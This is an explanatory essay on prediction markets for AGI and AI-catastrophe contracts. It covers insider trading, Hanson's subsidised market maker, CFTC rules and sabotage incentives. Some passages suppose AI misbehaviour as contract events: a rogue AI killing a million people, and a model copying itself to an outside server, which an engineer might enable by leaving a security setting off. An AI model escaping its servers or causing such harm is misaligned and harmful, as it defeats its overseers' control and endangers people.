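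In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish use this idea to explain why prediction markets were small. They sort traders into savers, who want to build wealth, gamblers, who want excitement, and sharps, who want to profit from better analysis. Savers and gamblers will pay a little to be in a market, and sharps make prices accurate by competing for that money. Whitaker and Mazlish think most prediction markets attract too few savers and gamblers for this to work.

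### Savers and gamblers

Savers buy stocks and bonds because companies and governments pay for the use of their money. Nobody uses the dollar that backs each pair of YES and NO shares, so traders as a group get back what they put in, minus fees. Even if the exchange pays interest, the average trader does no better than she would with a savings account. A saver who hopes to gain from AGI can buy technology stocks, which she can expect to rise in value even if she knows nothing about AI.

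Gamblers accept losing money on average, but they like bets that settle quickly. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 staked on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a match then in progress at the Napoli Cup, where no player ranked higher than 87th. Even for the 2020 US election, 42% of the trading before the vote came in the final week.

An AGI contract gives gamblers little to watch on most days. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" contracts suit them better because they settle weekly according to Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Asterisk notes that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure, but this hardly matters to gamblers who want a quick result.

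Trading on prediction markets has reached billions of dollars a month, although Whitaker and Mazlish had expected the markets to stay small even if every legal obstacle disappeared. Most of the growth came from sport. Asterisk tracked the contracts that might inform a decision, such as those on wars, tariffs and inflation. Trading in them peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and was about $466 million a month in early 2026. Trading in the median contract fell from $81,000 to $42,000. So far, sports bettors have not moved on to serious questions in large numbers.

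### Workers, insurers and investors

People also trade to hedge, accepting a small average loss in return for money when they would need it most. Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that many people want to hedge with event contracts. Investors mostly care how an event affects share prices or interest rates, and banks already sell them derivatives on those. They argue that if people badly wanted to hedge anything else, banks would have created a product for it. This inference from what banks sell is more convincing for investors than for workers.

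A translator can't buy a derivative on her own salary, but she could hedge by betting on AGI. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI at 13% and expects each dollar to matter twice as much to her if it arrives. The earlier formula for bets on catastrophe implies that she should pay up to 23 cents for a YES share. Experts need traders like her, who would willingly accept an expected loss.

The existing contracts would protect her badly, though. Suppose she thinks she has a 30% chance of losing her work this year if OpenAI announces AGI, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. She buys 10,000 YES shares at 13 cents each, for $1,300. If the chance of an announcement is 13%, then in 69% of the cases where she loses her work, OpenAI hasn't announced AGI and she loses the $1,300 too. A contract on employment or pay in her occupation would suit her much better.

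Investors in AI companies could sell her that protection, since they would probably be richest when they had to pay. But they have little use for the contracts on offer either. An investor who feared AI would disappoint would have to spend $88,000 on NO shares in the OpenAI contract to gain $12,000. A put option, which pays if a share falls below a set price, can return many times its cost. Options trading also drops steeply for later expiry dates, which suggests few investors want to hedge years ahead.

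An insurer that covers companies against harm from their AI systems might want a contract on AI accidents, but it would need a payout of millions of dollars, linked to the claims it receives. A contract with $78,000 of volume is too small to meet that need. The insurer can instead negotiate cover with a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

The lack of hedgers is weaker evidence about workers than Whitaker and Mazlish suggest. Workers can't show demand for a contract that nobody offers, and an exchange has little reason to offer one until it sees demand.

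### Buying AI shares instead

Anyone who thinks AGI is closer than other people believe can also buy shares in AI companies and chipmakers. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI this year while everybody else thinks 12%, and AGI would raise the value of AI shares by half of today's price. The 18-point difference makes the shares worth 9% more to her than they cost. If she buys $10,000 of them, she expects to gain $900 from being better informed.

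An AGI contract is a far more concentrated bet. A YES share priced at 12 cents is worth 30 cents to her, so she could expect the same $900 gain from 5,000 shares costing $600. But over six days in June, traders exchanged only 329 shares of Polymarket's OpenAI contract. Buying 5,000 would raise the price and eliminate much of her expected gain. By contrast, she could buy $1 million of a large company's shares without moving their price much, and expect to gain $90,000.

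Unlike betting contracts, shares have no deadline and need no one to rule on the outcome, and an investor can hold them for decades without giving up the return on her money. But they are a less precise bet on AGI. A chipmaker's shares can fall because of a trade dispute or a new competitor in the same month that a laboratory builds AGI. Governments might tax away the profits, or AI companies might compete so hard that their customers get most of the benefit. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone gains nothing from either shares or contracts.

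Traders can't yet buy listed shares in every AI laboratory, so some bet on what the companies will be worth when they list. In May 2026, The Information ran a headline about a "Pre-IPO Betting Boom on Prediction Markets". These contracts settle on a number, usually within a year or so, but the markets aren't deep. The contract on Anthropic's valuation had about four times the volume of the OpenAI contract, but also a wider spread. Listed shares are the main substitute, and they probably draw away many of the people with the most money and the strongest views on AI.

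### Experts without anyone to beat

If savers and gamblers stay away and hedgers find nothing useful, only sharps remain. Whitaker and Mazlish compare their position to joining a poker table where all the other players are champions. Sharps have reason to distrust any offer to trade, because the person making it may know something they don't. The no-trade theorem describes the extreme case, in which everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, so nobody accepts any offer.

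Real traders are more confident than that, but they still can't earn enough in a small market to justify their time. The trading firm Susquehanna joined Kalshi as a market maker in April 2024. Whitaker and Mazlish thought this would not help much because the market lacked savers and gamblers.

Employers' rules may keep some professionals from betting, even for fun. According to The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets*, Goldman Sachs forbids its staff to bet on contracts about financial markets and political events that could create a conflict of interest. A contract on AGI may fall outside that rule, but a cautious employee might avoid it rather than ask whether it's allowed.

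Experts could also trade for recognition. In *Prediction Markets Need Prestige*, Hanania accepts that weak demand is the main problem and suggests prestige as an incentive. The private bets on AI are consistent with this, since MacAskill, Moll and their partners put $300,000 at risk under their own names. Traders don't get that recognition from an anonymous Polymarket account.

### Why market makers fear insiders

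A market maker offers to trade before knowing who will accept. He gains half the spread from each uninformed trader and loses to anyone who knows the outcome. Suppose he thinks OpenAI has a 12% chance of announcing AGI. Some traders know whether it will, and the rest buy or sell YES shares at random. To break even, he must set his asking price at the probability of an announcement given that someone wants to buy, and his bid at the probability given that someone wants to sell.

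| Traders who know the answer | Bid for YES | Ask for YES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12¢ | 12¢ |
| 10% | 10¢ | 14.3¢ |
| 50% | 4.3¢ | 29¢ |
| 90% | 0.7¢ | 72.2¢ |

As the spread widens, uninformed traders leave. Insiders then make up a larger share of the remaining traders, so the market maker has to widen the spread again.

A market maker who fears insiders can protect himself by offering few shares, even at a narrow spread. The OpenAI contract's spread of only about a cent in June therefore doesn't necessarily mean that few insiders were trading. If a market maker sells 15 YES shares at 13 cents to someone who knows that an announcement is coming, he loses about $13. If he sells 10,000, he loses $8,700, and at half a cent of profit per share he would have to trade 1.74 million shares with uninformed people to recover.

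This fear is reasonable for contracts on AI companies, because some of their staff learn of announcements early. *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (Tech Times, February 2026) reported that the company had dismissed someone for using confidential information to bet. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, had flagged 77 suspicious positions across 60 accounts on events involving OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts staked more than $309,000 in the hours before the company unveiled its web browser. Good timing doesn't prove that any particular account belonged to an insider, and OpenAI hasn't revealed which trades led to the dismissal.

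### The leak of the extinction statement

A well-documented case of insider trading on an AI question occurred on Manifold in 2023. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. On 20 May, ten days before publication, a user named Quinesweeper opened contracts on whether a well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

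Traders who didn't know about the plan pushed the May contract from its opening 50% down to 10%. A user called Firstuserhere bought YES, at first on rumour, in bets of around 300 mana (about $3). Other users, who had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date, bought heavily. Some insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep collecting cheap shares without revealing that they had inside information. They also filled the comments with jokes, and some traders came to believe people were buying YES only as a joke.

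CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the contract, fearing that an early leak would spoil the launch. He sold his shares, hid some comments and removed the contract from public listings, but this made people more curious. Manifold told him that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets.

One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he put the chance of publication in May at only 55% because the insiders were also buying the June and July contracts. He bought NO in the May contract, partly because sellers of YES were hard to find, and lost a sizeable sum. Another user, Mira, acted as a market maker, offering to buy both YES and NO and profiting from swings in the price. Near the end, after privately confronting Firstuserhere, Mira stopped making a market and put more than 150,000 mana, about $1,500, on YES.

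On the last morning, Katja Grace, a researcher who had signed the statement, saw it go live on the web and bought until the price rose from 59% to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

Several outsiders worked out from the price that a statement was coming. But the price understated what the insiders knew, because they were deliberately keeping it low. The case also shows how a market maker can survive among insiders by noticing them in time and joining them. Someone with standing offers in a thinly traded contract on AGI would have to notice them before the first large order arrived.

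### What exchanges and laboratories forbid

Kalshi and Polymarket both announced new measures against insider trading on 23 March 2026, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). Polymarket's rules forbid trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to someone else, or on a tip from someone breaching such a duty. They also bar anyone with enough authority or influence to affect the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) adds that the rules cover both Polymarket's offshore exchange and its smaller American one. Kalshi's terms also ban trading on non-public information, according to Mondaq's *Do Your Insider Trading Policies Cover The Prediction Markets?*.

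Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks and other firms about their policies on prediction markets. Few had explicit rules, and Google had no comment, according to *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). OpenAI was one of the exceptions and forbids its staff to use confidential information on these markets. Apple followed in November with restrictions on employee participation, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

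Under Polymarket's rules, OpenAI's president could not bet on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. An engineer at another laboratory could, if he had no confidential information about OpenAI and his employer allowed it. If insiders obey the rules, market makers can offer more shares with less risk of losing money to them, but the price no longer reflects what the people best placed to predict the announcement know. If only the honest insiders obey, those who still trade are harder to spot, and traders on Polymarket's offshore exchange can use accounts that don't show their names.

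### Hanson's automated market maker

A sponsor can remove the market maker's fear by agreeing in advance to lose a fixed sum. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives the mathematics, which turns his parlour game with a pencil and chips into a formula. If an algorithm has sold *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, its cost function is

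*C* = *b* ln(e<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> + e<sup>*n*/*b*</sup>)

Each trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. The current price of a YES share is

e<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> / (e<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> + e<sup>*n*/*b*</sup>)

The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the depth. With a larger *b*, traders have to spend more to move the price.

Suppose *b* is 1,000. Before anyone trades, *y* and *n* are both zero, the price is 50 cents and *C* is 1,000 × ln 2, or $693.15. To bring the price to 90 cents, a trader has to buy 2,197 shares, which makes e<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> equal 9. *C* is then $2,302.59, so she pays the difference, $1,609. If the event happens, she collects $2,197, a profit of $588, which the sponsor loses.

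| Price moves from 50¢ to | YES shares bought | Trader pays | Sponsor loses if YES wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60¢ | 405 | $223 | $182 |
| 90¢ | 2,197 | $1,609 | $588 |
| 99¢ | 4,595 | $3,912 | $683 |
| 99.9¢ | 6,907 | $6,215 | $692 |

The sponsor can't lose more than *b* ln 2, or $693, however many shares people buy. This is because *C* is always at least as large as *y*, the payout if YES wins, and traders have paid all of *C* except the $693 it started with. The same holds for NO. *LMSR Implementation Notes* (2010) points out that the sponsor usually loses close to the maximum, because traders push the price almost to 0 or 100 cents once the answer becomes clear.

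The sponsor's maximum loss depends on the starting price. A sponsor who starts an AGI contract at 13 cents can lose up to $2,040 if the answer is YES, but only $139 if it is NO. If 13% is the right probability, her average loss is at most $386.

The subsidy also avoids the no-trade problem. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) presents this type of market maker as a remedy for thin markets and for the irrationality of betting against people who may know more. Traders as a group can profit because they compete for the sponsor's money as well as each other's. Insiders can take the whole subsidy but no more, and their trades reveal what they know.

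### What subsidies have bought

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, ran the subsidised market maker on Intrade in 2008. His software used Hanson's earlier design to keep offers open in six election contracts, and was meant to keep the spread to no more than about 2.5 points out of 100. Intrade waived its fees. *Automated Market Maker for certain Intrade contracts* (2008) gives his maximum loss as $5,193.84 on each of two contracts and $7,906.25 on each of the other four, about $42,000 in total.

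Four of the contracts were meant to show how government debt and the number of troops in Iraq would depend on who became president. One paid up to 100 points, depending on the size of the debt, but only if a Democrat did not become president. Dividing its price by the chance of that outcome gives the debt figure traders expected if it happened. If the contract traded at 45 and the chance was 40%, the implied figure would be about 112, which is impossible because the maximum is 100. A trader could sell the contract at 45, buy a share in "no Democratic president" at 40 and be sure of a profit of at least 5 points.

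McCluskey reported in *Automated Market Maker Results* (2008) that the implied figure was impossible about 48% of the time for debt and 22% for troops. He concluded that the four contracts had provided no valuable information. A contract on oil prices did somewhat better. Its price in September implied that oil futures would fall if Barack Obama won, and they did fall as the result became certain, though one election isn't enough to tell whether that was luck.

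A software bug then created a rough experiment by cutting the liquidity from McCluskey's market maker to 1/115 of its earlier level for most of the last week of October. Prices became more volatile but hardly more accurate, so the subsidy apparently hadn't been holding them at the wrong level. McCluskey thought part of the trouble was that Intrade's software made linked contracts awkward to trade. One reader suspected that few people knew about the subsidy because the contracts didn't mention it. Both explanations are plausible, so this test can't rule out that a subsidy would work on a simpler, better advertised question.

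On Manifold, the mana that creators pay to open a question funds an automated market maker. There is no known study of whether larger subsidies there improved accuracy, but having a market maker doesn't guarantee many traders. The contract on a rogue AI killing a million people had only eight. McCluskey later opened several Manifold questions on AI, including whether the first company to build AGI will prioritize corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the system or shut it down. He promised more questions if he got "a bit more trading".

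Polymarket instead pays people who keep offers open close to the current price. This encourages depth, and may help explain why two accounts maintained a one-cent spread in the OpenAI contract, if that contract qualified for the payments. But the rewards depend on how close the offers are to the current price, so market makers earn the same reward whether that price is right or wrong. They help accuracy only if someone better informed trades against them. There are no known results on whether these rewards have made prices more accurate.

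### What a sponsor would have to pay

Suppose an expert would need $50,000 to spend several months working out that the chance of AGI by some date is 30%, when the market price is 13 cents. With *b* at 1,000, moving the price to 30 cents would earn her only about $99 on average. To raise that to $50,000, the sponsor would have to set *b* at about 507,000. The sponsor would then pay the same on average as for hiring her directly, but would need about $1 million in reserve in case AGI arrived and traders pushed the price to the top. The expert would have to stake about $110,000, with a 70% chance of losing it.

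Hiring the expert is simpler, and the sponsor would get a written explanation as well as a probability. Whitaker and Mazlish make this case against subsidies more generally. They argue that a sponsor has to pay many traders to get a forecast from a market, but only one team to get it from a consultancy. They also argue that anyone can read the market price for free, so people who would benefit from it have little reason to help fund the subsidy, and that few decisions change because a probability is 63% instead of 60%.

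The main advantage of a market is that the sponsor doesn't need to know whom to hire. This matters with AGI because people with impressive credentials disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and the sponsor can't easily tell who is right. A subsidised market pays whoever turns out to be right, but for a question about 2040 the payment comes too late to help her choose.

AI forecasters could make small subsidies more effective. Asterisk's essay was written by the head of a company that entered AI programs in a play-money market in January 2024. The programs beat most of the human traders, even with the models available then. If a program can research a question for a few dollars, its owner has reason to collect even $99. But the sponsor could also run such a program herself, and a market would then be useful mainly for finding out which programs to trust.

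A subsidy seems most promising for questions where many people each know a little and the answer comes soon, such as whether a data centre will open on time or a model will reach a certain score. In a market on an OpenAI announcement, the people who know most may not trade. In a market on whether AGI will arrive in the 2040s, traders may know very little, and a sponsor could pay for a deep order book and still get a price that is mostly guesswork.

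## What the law and the exchanges allow

A sponsor who wants to pay for a market that can handle large trades needs an exchange that is allowed to list the contract. American exchanges can offer real-money contracts on a company announcing AGI, but a contract on an AI killing a million people would probably break both federal rules and those of the exchange Kalshi.

### The American rule

An exchange that offers event contracts to the American public must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts. A registered exchange can list a contract without the CFTC's approval by certifying that the contract complies with the law, and can open trading the next business day.

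Since 2010, the CFTC has had the power to bar any of these contracts that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything unlawful under federal or state law, but only if it also finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, wanted to prevent markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events". According to the law firm Cahill, the CFTC's own 2011 rule banned all five categories without defining them or specifically requiring a public-interest finding.

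The CFTC adopted a new rule on 4 December 2026. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency's proposal for the rule, explains that the agency reads the law to mean that a contract involves war only if something that happens in a war decides the payout. A contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz therefore involves war, but one on how much oil passes through the strait does not, even though fighting would change that amount.

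Under the proposal, an exchange can't avoid review by wording a contract loosely. If a contract is simply on whether Nicolás Maduro is out of office by some date, an assassination could settle it, so the CFTC would treat it as involving assassination. The exchange could prevent this by counting only certain exits, such as resignation, electoral defeat and natural death.

### Two AI contracts under the rule

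The table applies the June proposal to the two examples, along with two ways of rewriting the contract on deaths.

| Event that pays YES | Does it involve a listed activity? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces that it has built AGI | No | Allowed |
| AI causes a million deaths | Yes, because terrorism or war could settle it | Barred |
| AI causes a million deaths that no person or group intended | Unclear | Unclear |
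| Insurers' published losses from AI accidents pass $10 billion | Probably not | Probably allowed |

The public-interest test doesn't apply to bets on a company's statement about its technology, because such a statement is lawful and isn't a game. A false statement might defraud investors, but the CFTC's warning about loose wording covers only terrorism, war and assassination.

An announcement contract still has to meet the general requirement that no contract be easy to manipulate, and a few people at OpenAI could decide the outcome of this one by making a statement. The CFTC accepted a similar risk in June 2010, when it approved contracts on a film's opening-weekend revenue. The exchange's rules required film studios that traded to adopt internal firewalls, and barred employees who compiled the figures from trading. Congress banned box-office contracts by name a month later. It has not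 banned AGI contracts by name, and the CFTC is not known to have objected to Kalshi's.

Under the proposal, contracts on terrorism, assassination and war are "highly likely" to be against the public interest. Terrorism includes some cyberattacks, such as a politically motivated one that blacks out New York for more than a day. The contract on a million deaths fails because it covers deaths caused by AI in any way, including through terrorism or war. For example, a terrorist group could use a model to design a virus, or an army could lose control of autonomous weapons.

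A rewritten contract could exclude deaths that any person or group intended. Criminal law applies to people and companies, so a rogue AI acting alone might do nothing "unlawful", though its maker might have broken the law through negligence. But the proposal also treats any intentional killing of an individual outside the United States as assassination, without specifying that the killer must be human. The resolver would have to determine who or what intended the deaths, and the CFTC counts unclear settlement terms against a contract.

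A contract on insurers' losses looks more promising. The CFTC approved futures on catastrophe insurance in 1992, and the proposal would allow a contract on the published price of oil even though wars move that price. Insurers would first need to agree on which claims AI had caused and publish the total.

### How the limits developed

In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Hanson helped to design it. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as a market in terrorism, citing sample contracts on its website that included the assassination of Yasser Arafat. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day, before trading had begun, although no court or regulator had ruled against it.

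Later cases were more about whether the exchange was registered than whether its contracts were in bad taste. In November 2012 the CFTC sued Intrade, which was not a registered exchange, for offering Americans contracts on gold prices, economic statistics and acts of war. Intrade then shut out its American customers. In January 2022 Polymarket paid a $1.4 million penalty for running an unregistered exchange and agreed to block Americans. In 2025 it returned to the United States by buying a registered exchange, but its main exchange stayed offshore.

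Kalshi had registered from the start, so its dispute with the CFTC was about the subject matter of its contracts. In 2023 the CFTC barred Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, arguing that "gaming" covered betting of any kind. A federal court in Washington rejected that argument in September 2024, holding that gaming means playing games and that an election isn't a game. The CFTC's definition would have let it review every event contract, including those on AGI, because they all involve staking money on an uncertain outcome. The CFTC now agrees with the court and says that its order against Kalshi was wrong.

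Kalshi also refuses to pay out on deaths. In early 2026 it had a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. When an air strike killed him, many YES holders expected a dollar a share. Kalshi instead settled the contract at a price from before his death, as its rules provided, and gave customers refunds after they complained. An exchange can exclude death from a contract on a political leader because leaders can also leave office in other ways, but the same exclusion would void a contract on an AI catastrophe in the case that traders were betting on.

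### The position in December 2026

The new rule keeps the court's reading of gaming. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the CFTC defines gaming as the "game itself", such as a sports match. According to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*, the rule takes effect 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register and confirms the CFTC's view that contracts on elections are outside this kind of review.

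Under the June proposal, the CFTC would have ten days after a contract's listing to begin a review and 90 days to complete it. If it issued no order by then, trading could continue. Exchanges could therefore list a doubtful AI contract first and defend it afterwards, if they were willing to risk the publicity.

Congress could still tighten the limits. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, wants it to strike down the new rule, though Hindustan Times notes that this would have to survive a presidential veto. Striking it down would presumably bring back the 2011 rule, which is worded more broadly. Schiff's DEATH BETS Act, introduced in March 2026, would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and individual deaths without requiring a public-interest finding. It is not known to have passed. In April, eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, asked the CFTC for a similar ban that also covered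 elections and sport. None of these proposals mentions company announcements about AI.

The larger legal fight is over sports contracts. States argue that these are gambling, which they have the right to license and tax. Federal law puts the contracts under the CFTC if they are swaps, a class of derivative that includes contracts whose payment depends on an event with potential economic consequences. National Law Review's *CFTC Draws the Line Between Event Contracts and “Casino-Style Gambling Products”* reports that one federal appeals court thought sports contracts were probably swaps, while two others thought they probably were not. The CFTC considers them swaps and has proposed saying so in its regulations.

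An AGI announcement has much clearer economic consequences than a tennis match, so these contracts would probably remain legal even if the states won. But most of Kalshi's trading is on sport, and if the exchange lost the income from it, it might have less money to spend on interest payments and obscure contracts.

PredictIt, a small research exchange, operates under a letter from CFTC staff that restricts it to political and economic questions that don't involve war, terrorism or assassination. Polymarket's offshore exchange has accepted many contracts on war, but in March 2026, after public criticism, it withdrew one on the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

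### Would traders cause a disaster to win a bet?

The main moral objection to these markets is that somebody might cause a disaster to collect the payout. The CFTC gives this as a reason to bar contracts on terrorism, and adds that attackers could buy NO shares to make an attack look unlikely. In a thin market, a laboratory hiding a dangerous model might likewise hold down the price of a contract on an AI disaster for a few hundred dollars.

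A trader who causes a disaster to win a bet can't win more than the other side has staked. If people had staked $78,000 against an AI disaster, as much as the whole volume of Polymarket's OpenAI contract by June, the incentive would be weak, because anyone able to kill a million people would surely have easier ways to make that amount. A market with $100 million staked against disaster would offer a much larger reward. Making the market deep enough for its price to be informative would therefore also make the objection more serious.

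NO holders stand to lose as much as a saboteur betting YES would gain, which gives them a reason to prevent the disaster. This only partly offsets the risk, because one saboteur may be enough to cause an accident, while a thousand NO holders with $78 each at stake have little reason to act and may have no access to the laboratory.

People can already use shares and options to profit from sabotage, and on a larger scale than with event contracts. Someone planning to sabotage an AI company could buy put options on its suppliers, which gain value when the share price falls. In 2017 a man bought put options on the German football club Borussia Dortmund and then bombed its team bus. He injured a player and a police officer, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Banning event contracts therefore wouldn't remove the incentive. But the case also shows that a few people will act on it,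 so the existence of options doesn't fully justify opening a new market. Stockbrokers also know their customers' names, while Polymarket's offshore exchange often doesn't.

Bettors more often seem to go after the evidence than the event:

- In November 2025, someone made an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's online map of Ukraine, showing a Russian advance just before a Polymarket contract that relied on the map was due to settle. It is not clear who did it or why.
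- In March 2026, an Israeli journalist, Emanuel Fabian, said that Polymarket bettors had threatened him to make him change a report about an Iranian missile strike.
- In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words, because people had bet on whether anyone would say them.

Armstrong's joke is the closest parallel to an AGI announcement, since an OpenAI official could settle a contract on one just as easily. A bettor could also break into a company's social media account and post a false announcement, or forge an incident report. All of these are much easier than building AGI or killing a million people.

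The objection that traders might cause a disaster to profit from it is weakest for the largest disasters, because nobody can collect after extinction and few people could cause a million deaths. It is strongest for the near misses that Stuart Armstrong recommended as a substitute. Suppose a contract pays if a laboratory reports that a model has copied itself to an outside server, and YES costs 10 cents. An engineer who bought $5,000 of shares at that price would gain $45,000 if it happened, and might need only to leave one security setting off. A contract on small incidents would need strict limits on who could trade and how much they could stake, which would reduce trading.

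### How much of the thinness is due to law?

The law can't be the main reason that announcement contracts are thinly traded. Kalshi offers them to Americans under federal supervision. Polymarket's main exchange excludes Americans, which must reduce its number of traders, but its contract on Jesus Christ's return was under the same restriction and still traded far more than the one on OpenAI. Uncertainty about the law may have kept some banks and funds away from event contracts in general, but it would not explain why the traders who did come chose other subjects.

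American law and Kalshi's policy on deaths are each enough to explain why no registered exchange is known to list an AI catastrophe contract. Offshore trading provides a test of this explanation, because the CFTC's bans don't reach it in practice. The CFTC expects that barring a popular contract would push trade abroad, and counts this as a reason against a ban. War contracts seem to confirm this, as they are heavily traded on Polymarket's offshore exchange. However, no AI catastrophe contract is known to have been listed there. The episode with the nuclear contract suggests that Polymarket might refuse one to protect its reputation, particularly now that it also needs American regulators' goodwill, or too few people may have asked for one.

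Manifold avoids most of the legal obstacles because it uses play money and lets users write contracts on mass death. Users have written many of these contracts, but few people trade them. Some users do bet heavily on AI questions that resolve soon, as they did on the extinction statement. Play money is an imperfect guide because it gives insurers and frightened workers no reason to take part. Still, allowing catastrophe contracts has not been enough to attract much trading on Manifold, and Kalshi's legal, real-money contracts on COVID-19 also drew little.
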